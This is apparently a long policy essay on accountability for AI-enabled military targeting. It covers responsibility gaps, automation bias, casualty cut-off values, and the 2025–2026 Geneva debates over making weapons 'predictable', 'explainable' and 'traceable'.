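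A commander who knows neither the evidence for an output nor how often such outputs are right will find it much harder to defend relying on it. Quéguiner argues that commanders must be convinced, on all the information they have, that a target is military, and that they must seek more information if in doubt. He considers bombing on mere suspicion a violation of the principle of distinction. With the lower threshold, only 27% of the nominations in the hypothetical city were military buildings, so a nomination was probably wrong and could justify only further investigation.

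With a second, independent source, 87% of the nominations were right. The law sets no percentage at which reliance becomes reasonable, and at 87%, 13 of every 100 buildings bombed would still be civilian. Whether a commander should check further depends on what would be lost by checking. In the command-post case, the operations officer decided at 14:24 to refuse another drone pass because the aircraft had to leave by 16:00. If a drone could have sent new images within an hour, there would have been time to review them and still attack, and the refusal would be difficult to defend, whatever the score was.

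The standard could also change as software spreads. If most trained commanders approve nominations after reading a summary, a defendant can claim to have done what a reasonable commander does. Courts don't have to accept a common practice as a reasonable one, but judges with no experience of targeting may hesitate to condemn it. Software can also raise the standard. Quéguiner argues that armed forces must use the most effective means of reconnaissance reasonably available. If a program reliably finds clinics that analysts miss, a commander who has it but doesn't use it may be acting unreasonably.

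### The duty to investigate

The 1949 Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and bring them before a court. The Protocol also requires commanders who learn of breaches by their subordinates to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

These duties depend on somebody suspecting a breach, and lawful attacks can also kill civilians. If a file contains the words "command post" and a commander's approval, a reviewer may conclude that the attack was an honest mistake and close the case. The facts that would raise suspicion, such as the lowered threshold and the refused drone pass, may be found only through the investigation that the reviewer has decided not to open. At al-Qaim, American investigators apparently stopped before establishing whether software was involved.

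German prosecutors have investigated a commander's reliance on an informant. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed many civilians, though the informant had repeatedly assured the Germans that only insurgents were at the site. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed this, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany's investigation had been adequate. The prosecutors could ask what the informant had said and how often Klein's staff had checked. To examine a commander's reliance on a program in the same way, they would need the program's output, its threshold and a record of what the commander saw on screen.

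Armed forces have another reason to investigate a strike, even when nobody seems to have committed a crime. Dorsey points out that the assessment after a strike informs the precautions for later ones. A model that misclassifies clinics as command posts will probably do so again. If an armed force doesn't look for the cause after one such strike, it will find it hard to argue that it did everything feasible to verify the next target.

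### Too few people to blame, or the wrong one

Before most armies had machine learning, philosophers were discussing machines whose actions nobody could fairly be held responsible for. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators lose some of that control, so there may be outcomes for which nobody can justly be blamed.

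Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The commander can't control which targets it chooses. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

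His argument applies less directly to decision-support systems, since a person approves each attack and could refuse. In the command-post case, many people could be held responsible, but each played a small part and has an excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it occurs in any large organisation. Software makes it worse by involving more people who are far from the attack, such as developers, and by doing some of the work that a responsible person used to do.

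In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture.

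The gap and the crumple zone can occur in the same case. A criminal court might acquit everyone involved in the command-post attack because nobody had the necessary intent. The armed force might then reprimand the analyst for opening only two of the six images. The analyst would then take the blame for a threshold and a screen layout that other people had chosen.

### Tracking, tracing and distributed agency

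In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping people responsible. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

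The command-post system fails the tracking condition fairly clearly. A note in the file recorded that the vehicles had left, which was a reason to doubt the target, but the summary still read "command post with vehicles in yard". Under a better design, the note would have lowered the score or appeared on the commander's screen.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. The developer may understand the model but not know about this war, while the commander knows the war but not the model. The operations officer changed the threshold and perhaps understood what that would do to the list. Tracing in this sense also differs from traceability. A log can show that the officer lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, but if the officer had no idea how many more civilian buildings this would add to the list, he or she lacked the understanding that the condition requires.

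Both conditions leave open how much understanding is enough. One well-informed engineer at the supplier seems too little for thousands of strikes to count as under human control. The conditions also allow that a system might be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each of its actions, if it responds to the right reasons. Many people who demand a human decision before every attack would reject that.

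Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, starts from the idea that people and machines share agency. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), Bo (2025) argues that people shape the software through data, labels and design, and that the software then shapes what people choose. She cites Sparrow and his colleague Adam Henschke, who contrast a centaur, in which a human head directs a mechanical body, with a minotaur, in which AI directs several people. An analyst who spends a shift opening files in the order software ranked them is closer to the minotaur.

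This describes the work well, but shared agency doesn't automatically divide responsibility. If two officers each know that a building is a clinic and jointly order its destruction, each is fully responsible. Similarly, a program's large causal role reduces its users' responsibility only if the program deprived them of knowledge or of a real chance to act differently. The commander has a better excuse if the doubts were hidden than if they were on the first screen, even though the vision model did the same work in both cases.

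### The reply that people chose to use the system

Wood (2024), replying to the philosopher Isaac Taylor's article on collective responsibility, argues that there is hardly ever a responsibility gap. In almost all cases, one or more people are obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a system and for the consequences. They could have tested it longer, limited it to certain places or left it switched off.

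The reply is persuasive about moral responsibility. Users can't predict exactly what a learning system will do, but they can know that it is unpredictable. If 73% of nominations were wrong in testing and an officer fields the software without extra checks, the officer can't treat the resulting deaths as bad luck. Many people accept the same reasoning about drunk drivers, who don't know whom they will hit but know that driving drunk is dangerous.

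The reply is weaker as an account of the law, because the officer is responsible for adopting a risky policy, and few war crimes consist of that. It may also be unclear who decided to deploy the system. Maven, for example, reached its more than 100,000 users through decisions at several levels of the Pentagon, and a user who opens the program because everyone in the unit does has hardly made the decision to deploy it.

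Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, concedes that gaps exist but denies that machines create them. According to Bo, Heller argues that nobody commits a crime when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle he sincerely believes is a tank. On this view, a gap caused by autonomous weapons would be a concern only if it were larger than the existing one.

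"Larger" can refer to the number of mistaken strikes that no one answers for, or to their share of all mistaken strikes. Suppose an army's staff, working without software, order 100 mistaken strikes in a year, and someone answers for five of them. With software they order 50, and someone answers for one. The number of unanswered strikes falls from 95 to 49, but their share rises from 95% to 98%. Someone who cares most about deaths will prefer the software, while someone who thinks each family is owed an answer may find it worse, although even they would presumably not want the additional 50 strikes.

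Bo objects that the existing gap is not inevitable. Citing the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, she argues that calling something a "mistake" can hide systemic failures, in which the planner blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. She wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. She expects prosecutors to focus less on intent and more on foreseeable risks and failures to supervise.

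Such a change would cover people whom the present law does not, including the operations officer. It could also worsen the crumple zone problem that Bo herself warns about, because the person with a formal duty to supervise is usually the one at the screen. To avoid that, prosecutors would have to ask who had the power to reduce a risk as well as who was watching when the harm occurred. They would also have to prove that a programmer's choice led foreseeably to a death years later, which Bo thinks may be impossible when the model is opaque.

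### Separating human errors from machine errors

Heller (2025) defends autonomous weapons in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, but argues that using one is permissible in a given situation only if it can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state must show that it can. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting.

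Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison cleanly, because armies mostly use people and machines together, which makes human and machine errors hard to separate. She mentions the forced error, in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier features of the system made it inevitable. In the command-post case, the commander missed doubts that a language model had left out of the summary and a designer had put behind a button. Calling the result 60% human and 40% machine would be arbitrary.

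Despite this objection, an armed force can still make part of the comparison, because it can compare whole arrangements instead of their parts. In the hypothetical city, reviewer B made the software's list more accurate, and one can see that without assigning each remaining error to a person or a program. An armed force could give the same test files to a team without software and compare the results. That would also provide some of the statistics on human targeting errors that Bo says are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under pressure and that figures exist on how accurately soldiers shoot, but neither measures how often an army's analysts mistake a clinic for a command post.

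Bo's objection is stronger when investigators need to find out who should answer for a single strike. They can still ask whether the strike would have happened without the lowered threshold, or with the image analyst's note on the first screen. But several changes might each have prevented the same strike, so these tests produce a list of causes without dividing the blame. That list may be enough for an army that wants to repair its system, but a court also needs to know which of the people who contributed to the strike acted wrongly.

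Bo and Heller also disagree about what a machine would have to do to comply with the law. Bo argues that distinguishing civilians from combatants requires judging context as well as recognising objects. Heller replies that IHL mostly relies on visible signs, such as uniforms, white flags and raised hands, so that frightened soldiers can apply it. He concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as when two boys are playing with toy guns.

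His argument works better for a tank than for the supposed command post. A tank is a military objective because of what it is, and a soldier can usually see that. An ordinary building becomes a military objective through its use, location or purpose, if attacking it also offers a definite military advantage. A clinic and a headquarters may both have radio masts and look identical from above. They differ in who works inside, which a better camera won't reveal.

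### Putting numbers on proportionality

Proportionality is even harder to reduce to recognition, because a commander must weigh civilian lives against a military gain. Jessica Dorsey, who commented on the al-Qaim strike, argues that software encourages commanders to treat this judgment as arithmetic. Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that systems which supposedly only assist people may constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

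Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is older than the current software. It is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander may be able to approve a strike without asking a higher authority. The United States and some of its allies have used such values. Dorsey also quotes an officer from the reporting on Lavender, who said that 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for each member of Hamas without special permission. She fears that a figure meant to guide approvals becomes a substitute for judgement, and that programs which produce estimates in seconds will speed this up. Automation bias and anchoring would then make commanders less likely to question the estimate.

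Suppose the cut-off is five and the software predicts four civilian deaths at the command post. Four may be an average. The building might be empty nine days out of ten and hold 40 patients on the tenth, so the commander needs to know whether patients are there on the day of the strike. The number also doesn't show what the attack would achieve. Four deaths might be proportionate if the building directs an offensive, but excessive if it houses only a broken radio. And if a unit carries out 100 such strikes, it can expect to kill 400 civilians without any of the strikes going to a higher authority.

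A defender of cut-off values can reply that the values determine who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. Used properly, they protect civilians by sending the most dangerous strikes to senior officers. The law requires commanders to consider the harm they expect, so they need an estimate. A written figure is easier to check afterwards than a general impression. If the software predicted four deaths on average and investigators later count nine, the armed force can correct the model.

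Dorsey also overstates a limit of the technology when she writes that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Many programs output probabilities, and an interface could show "probably none, possibly 40" instead of "4", which would help the commander ask a better question about the building.

Her argument is strongest where a program's output can't be marked right or wrong. An armed force can hide a known clinic among its test files and see whether the software recognises it. It can't test proportionality this way, because there is no agreed answer to how many lives a command post is worth. Heller's comparison of error rates depends on such answers. A panel of experienced commanders could judge the same cases as the software, but they might disagree with one another, and a program trained on their majority view would learn what commanders tend to accept. The commander who approves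 the attack would still have to give a reason for accepting four deaths for this building, other than that the number is below five.

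## What states ask for as a condition of human control

The law places its duties on people, but a commander can't weigh expected deaths against a military gain if nobody can foresee what the software will do or understand its output. Many governments have therefore begun to discuss what requirements a military system must meet before people may use it. Most of their proposals draw on the same four: the system should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

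### Control before, during and after an attack

These proposals are based on three needs. Before an attack, a commander has to foresee roughly what the system will do. While the system is running, somebody has to understand it well enough to intervene. Afterwards, people have to know what happened so that they can answer for the result.

A commander's ability to foresee what a weapon will do comes mostly from testing. Suppose an autonomous weapon identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in tests and its errors are independent. If a commander lets it attack 20 times, the chance of at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a limit of three attacks, the chance is about 14%. The commander can work out both figures without knowing how the weapon recognises a vehicle, but they hold only if the battlefield resembles the test conditions.

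Explainability helps here indirectly. An engineer who learns from a heat map that the model recognises trucks by the snow around them will expect it to fail in summer. Traceability also helps, because test results apply only to the version tested, and somebody has to show that the crew is using that version.

An explanation is most useful while a person can still act on it. An analyst who sees that a target nomination is based on one rooftop antenna can look at the antenna before passing the file on. Once an autonomous weapon is in flight, its crew can at most check that it is staying within its limits, so they must understand those limits before they activate it.

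Accountability depends mainly on traceability. An explanation can help an investigator, for instance by showing how much a false report raised a score, but only if someone kept the explanation or the model and data needed to reproduce it.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, says that accountability depends on meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of that control. In comments on another part of the same draft, the coalition added that understanding a system's effects depends on all four properties. This last claim is too strong for simple weapons, since a crew can learn what a radar-homing missile will do without any explanation of a particular shot. It is more convincing for software that nominates buildings as targets, because its mistakes vary from one building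 to the next.

### Principles without legal force

Governments have endorsed these ideas in several short documents. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI for other states to endorse. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague that year and continued in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. A UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024 led to the Secretary-General's report on states' views.

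| Instrument | Wording | Systems covered | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence principles, 2020 | Under "Traceable": staff have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", with "transparent and auditable methodologies" | All the Pentagon's AI, for combat or not | Department policy | Auditors still use the 2021 memo that reaffirmed them |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Under "Explainability and Traceability": applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | AI that NATO and its members develop or use | Political commitment | NATO's revised strategy of 2024 kept them |
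| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods, data and documentation are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Military AI, expressly including decision-support systems | None | Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024 |
| Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Staff can "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" | AI in the military domain | None | The next summit, in 2026, produced a new text with fewer backers |
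| General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) and the Secretary-General's report (2025) | The report lists "explainability, understandability and traceability" without defining them | Mainly "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" | None | Led to a first UN meeting on the wider subject in June 2026 |

The American principle is titled "Traceable", but it first requires staff to understand the technology. Its auditing requirement covers how people built the system. In the command-post case, the Pentagon could meet that requirement with good documentation of the vision model's training data and still have no record of the officer who lowered the threshold. The Political Declaration repeats much of this wording and limits the audience to a state's own defence personnel, which excludes courts and bereaved families.

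The Seoul text is more demanding because staff must be able to explain and trace a particular output, such as the score of 0.83. It also includes "trust", which is odd because the experiments on automation bias found that people readily trust bad advice.

Support for the summit texts has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul document. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 states present in A Coruña signed the text there, and that the United States and China did not. Refusal to sign a whole declaration is weak evidence of a government's view of explainability, because the government may have had other objections.

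### What NATO's wording leaves open

*Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Christie, Ertan and colleagues, 2023) examines the American and NATO principles. It treats explainability and traceability as interrelated and proposes acceptable limits on the scope of both. NATO's own text gives little guidance on where to set those limits.

The heading is explainability and traceability, but the commitment beneath it is that applications will be understandable and transparent, which are different properties. A supplier that discloses every number inside a neural network has been transparent, but no analyst can use those numbers to explain a score. An armed force could also produce an easily understood summary and keep no record of it. Either could claim to meet part of the commitment without achieving both explainability and traceability.

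NATO also doesn't specify who must understand the application, although a system that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an analyst. The word "appropriately" could cover such differences, but it leaves each armed force to judge its own compliance.

The principle allows checks "at either a NATO and/or national level". If one ally supplies the vision model, another flies the drone and a third drops the bomb, each can assume that another has checked the model. If a fault in the model then causes a strike on a clinic, the principle doesn't specify which ally should have found it.

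Some flexibility is reasonable. A ship's close-in missile defence has seconds to fire, so a written reason for each shot would be pointless, but a record of what its radar detected would still be useful. When an analyst can study a building for an hour, both a written reason and a sensor record are practical. A principle with an explicit limit based on the time available would be easier to apply than one that relies on the word "appropriately".

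### The Geneva drafts

Such wording could become binding law only through the process in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980, and its protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A group of governmental experts has been discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The group works by consensus, so a single party can block a text.

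From 2024, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version dated 26 November 2024, which he revised repeatedly over the next year.

By its 18 December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) did not mention explainability or traceability by name. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in an online meeting the following month complained that the draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Explainability was not on that list.

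The December draft still addressed all three stages of control. For foresight, it would prohibit using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also suggested limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. For understanding, it called for training and for testing that included realistic simulations. For accountability, it kept responsibility with states and people, and required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations of the law. It described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase already used in the talks for what lawful use requires.

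The draft's closest provision to explainability was a recommendation that states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". That would be a low standard for a targeting screen. A commander could understand a yellow box labelled "command post" beside a highlighted "confirm" button without learning that "clinic" had scored 0.44. The draft also recommended measures against automation bias, which might lead a designer to display the runner-up category, but it didn't mention the reasons for an output. Its testing and training provisions would help people understand what a type of weapon can do in general, but not why it selected a particular vehicle.

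### The September dispute

The words returned in paragraph 40(c) of the draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of a session apparently held on 2 September, indicates that one of the paragraph's two sentences concerned predictable and reliable operation and the other contained the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable".

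Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, which aren't official records. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September, "Stop Killer Robots" appears as "Slovakia, Robert", and Panama's comment on the loss of the word "explainable" is too garbled to interpret safely. Most of the other positions are clear because speakers gave reasons and answered each other. The official document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, confirms the dates of both drafts.

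| Request | Who made it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" | Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama | Compliance with IHL, human control and accountability depend on them |
| Add "adequately" or "sufficiently" | Australia, Singapore, Japan | The required standard was unclear, and the terms have separate technical meanings |
| Qualify "predictable" | Türkiye | Nobody can guarantee how a learning system will behave |
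| Prefer "explainable" alone to "traceable" | United Kingdom | The two ideas are closely related, and "explainable" is clearer |
| Delete the subparagraph | United States, Israel | Concerns about terminology, unclear standards and the connection with IHL |

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. He had put "adequately" back before "reliable", kept "predictable" and "traceable", and dropped "explainable". He had also removed an earlier paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, so 40(c) became 39(c). He had apparently told delegations why he dropped "explainable", but nobody repeated his reason that afternoon. The United Kingdom had argued for keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable".

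Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the deletion but didn't make their consent depend on reversing it. When the United States proposed deleting the whole subparagraph and Israel agreed, Pakistan, Austria, Peru, Ireland, Panama, Switzerland and Belgium defended the remaining text. Switzerland asked how a state that couldn't predict a system's effects could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage. Pakistan said it wasn't seeking absolute predictability but couldn't see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Peru warned that if others sought further deletions, it would ask to restore "explainable".

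Türkiye's point about predictability is correct. A weapon that is right 95% of the time should make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 attacks, but nobody can predict which attacks will go wrong. Pakistan and Austria were ready to discuss qualifiers, so this part of the dispute looked solvable. But adding a word like "adequately" doesn't settle much, because one delegation might call the same weapon adequately predictable for three attacks on tanks in a desert, and another might reject it for any use in a town.

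### What "traceable" meant to each side

Israel objected most to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how that standard related to IHL. Other delegations did understand the word differently. The British representative described it as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and said it is generally not about tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Pakistan tied it directly to accountability. The University of Nottingham's delegation, which had observer status, proposed "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors" of the weapon.

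These definitions would lead to different records in the command-post case. Nottingham's would require keeping the image, the two category scores and the nomination. Britain's would add the source of the training data and perhaps the reason the model assigned the label. Neither clearly covers the operations officer's refusal of another drone pass, although Pakistan's reason for wanting the word suggests that a definition should.

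Requiring only that systems be "explainable", as Britain prefers, would also not guarantee investigators an explanation to review, because a program can show an analyst the reasons for a score and then delete them.

The vague wording was a reason to define the terms, and Nottingham had offered a one-sentence definition of each. It defined explainability, for instance, as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". But it offered the definitions on the last full day before the deadline, when delegations were trying to avoid new text.

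The American position is harder to understand, since one of the Pentagon's own principles had been titled "Traceable" for six years. The delegation said it was willing to work with the concepts, but that they needed much more work. It also wanted the surrounding measures to state that their purpose was to promote compliance with IHL. Ireland and Pakistan were open to that. Switzerland was too, but pointed out that the measures were recommendations and could serve other purposes.

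The difference probably depends on who interprets the word. The Pentagon decides what its own principle requires, but if the same word entered an international instrument, other governments could cite it after a strike and ask for the trace. The American delegation didn't give this reason, but Türkiye expressed a related concern the next day. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its representative said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An armed force could still keep full records under that reading, but outsiders might not see them.

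### A duty to keep logs

Utrecht University, speaking also for an Asian research institute, suggested avoiding the argument about labels by spreading the substance of the four terms through the text. The delegation thought the text already contained most of it. The ban on weapons with effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon's expected use and effects covered explainability. Traceability was the least represented.

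To fix this, Utrecht proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigating incidents. States would keep enough records, "such as operational logs", to recount and review how the weapon functioned. This answers Israel's objection better than an adverb would, because an armed force can tell whether it has kept a log. But the sentence covers only the weapon's functioning. For the drone at Zaporizhzhia, such a log could show which object the software recognised before the crash, but not who chose a petrol station in a city.

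No delegation took up the proposal when the group discussed that paragraph on 3 September. By then the paragraph was weaker. The British representative noticed that the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action had gone, which left states having to ensure "internal mechanisms" with no stated purpose. She suggested adding "for addressing incidents". The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it didn't consider the duty an existing legal obligation. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", and Panama asked to keep "must".

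This may matter more to an investigator than the removal of the word "explainable". An armed force that has to investigate incidents needs logs, but one that only has to have mechanisms could comply by setting up an office that records complaints and closes them without investigating them.

The description of the human role also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Nottingham wanted "human" restored before "control". Stop Killer Robots and Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in the same part of the text. Sri Lanka's representative warned that this phrase could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and that a state might claim human supervision wasn't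 feasible in intense fighting.

### The adopted report

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The chair had stopped the clock that day, a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing a deadline. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

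In den Bosch summarised the result the following week for the committee preparing the convention's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, he described a broad range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The report also covers responsibility and accountability. The group recommended that the conference endorse all the elements without deciding their legal nature.

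He mentioned neither predictability nor traceability, but he was condensing a long text into a few sentences, so the omission doesn't prove that the group deleted them on the last night. The draft of 3 September doesn't prove that they survived, because the United States and Israel still opposed the subparagraph that afternoon. Only the wording of the official report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, can show whether they remained. Until someone checks it, it is unsafe to claim that states agreed on traceability in Geneva. The claim that they agreed on understanding rests on the chair's own account.

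Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Austria said the report's ambition was well below expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The United Kingdom, China and Russia welcomed the consensus. Russia added that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

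A state that joined the consensus on understanding can't easily argue later that nobody needs to understand what its weapons will do. But people can understand a weapon's expected effects from testing alone, so a requirement about effects in general doesn't oblige anyone to explain why the weapon attacked a particular vehicle, or to keep the data that would show why.

### Two more years

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that its parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

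Some delegations would not agree to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on a verb that English-language reports translate as "develop" or "elaborate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one.

The UN General Assembly had been pressing for what the majority wanted. In resolution 80/57, it called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which, by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiations. Such a vote can't bind states that oppose a treaty, and the consensus rule lets those states block one within the convention.

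The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit the mandate. The experts can now write articles instead of listing elements, so supporters of "explainable" have a chance to reintroduce the word with a definition. But no one has yet agreed that the articles will be binding, and a state that expects them to become law may resist a word it would have accepted in a recommendation.

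### Weapons inside the text, decision support outside

Even a strong Geneva instrument would not cover most of the software in the targeting cycle. The December draft covered only weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A program that nominates a building for a commander's approval falls outside the draft because it doesn't attack anything.

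In the last days before the group adopted its report, delegations were still arguing about where exactly this boundary lies. On 4 September the chair recorded two understandings of the final paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons:

- A weapon's capability decides whether it is covered, whatever its designers intended or its main function is.
- A weapon is not covered where the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. It remains covered if they only set a category and leave it to choose objects within that category.

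The Zaporizhzhia drone would be covered if, as the wreckage suggests, people specified a type of object and the drone selected which one to attack. A missile fired at the supposed command post would not be covered, because the commander approved that particular building. The Patriot air-defence system is a less clear case. It can engage targets by itself, so it seems to be covered even when its crew operates it manually, unless the exception for targets that people have determined applies.

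During the debate on that exception, one delegation argued that once people have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to a United Nations transcript. Decision-support software undermines this assumption. In the hypothetical city, a weapon that attacked every nomination on its own would hit a military building 27% of the time. If reviewer A approved the targets first, without distinguishing right nominations from wrong ones, the figure would still be 27%. The first arrangement would be covered, but the exception would probably exclude the second. The chair's explanation doesn't address whether people have "themselves determined" a target when they accept a program's proposal in seconds.

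The text can also cover only part of a single attack. A program might recommend sending a drone to search a district for rocket launchers, and the drone might then choose a launcher by itself. The text would cover the drone but not the program that recommended the search. An investigator relying on records kept under the text could reconstruct the last minutes of the flight without learning why the drone was sent to that district.

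There are good reasons for keeping decision support out of the Geneva text. The group's mandate is limited to autonomous weapons, and the group only just reached consensus on those after three years and 30 days of formal meetings. Norway's delegate compared the final compromise to a "razor-thin" landing zone. Adding decision support software would require a definition that includes programs for ranking targets but excludes those for weather forecasting and fuel planning, which also affect strikes. Governments would also be reluctant to reveal the intelligence sources behind a target list.

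A further argument is that a person who approves an attack is already bound by IHL and can refuse. With an autonomous weapon, nobody can refuse the particular target, so the weapon needs special rules. This argument is persuasive for prohibitions. Banning a database because its effects are unpredictable would make little sense if competent analysts check every result, and some such software may reduce civilian harm, for example by finding a clinic that people missed.

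The argument for applying rules only to autonomous weapons is less persuasive for records and interfaces. The cases that have caused most concern about targeting software, in Gaza and at Minab, involve programs that support human decisions. Human approval also creates a particular need for traceability, because it attributes to a person a choice that software may have shaped. With an autonomous weapon, investigators at least know that no operator picked the specific target. Rules that covered only autonomous weapons would also give states an incentive to avoid them by adding a quick human approval to an otherwise automatic process.

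Many of the Geneva measures could apply to targeting software as well as to weapons. Testing, training, steps against automation bias, understandable interfaces and Utrecht's logs are as practical for a ranking program as for a drone, although self-destruct mechanisms and geographic limits on attacks are not. States could therefore keep the prohibitions for weapons and extend the duties on testing, interfaces and record-keeping to software that proposes, scores or ranks targets. The defence bill that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2026 takes a similar approach, requiring traceability for both autonomous weapons and software meant to influence the use of force.

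The General Assembly's separate work on military AI is the obvious place for such duties, because the resolution that started it focuses on areas other than autonomous weapons. But the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, and dividing the subject between two forums could put the same system under different rules. A vision model that labels buildings for an analyst can also guide a drone, and engineers might have to keep its version history only for the drone, although a labelling error could kill people in either case.
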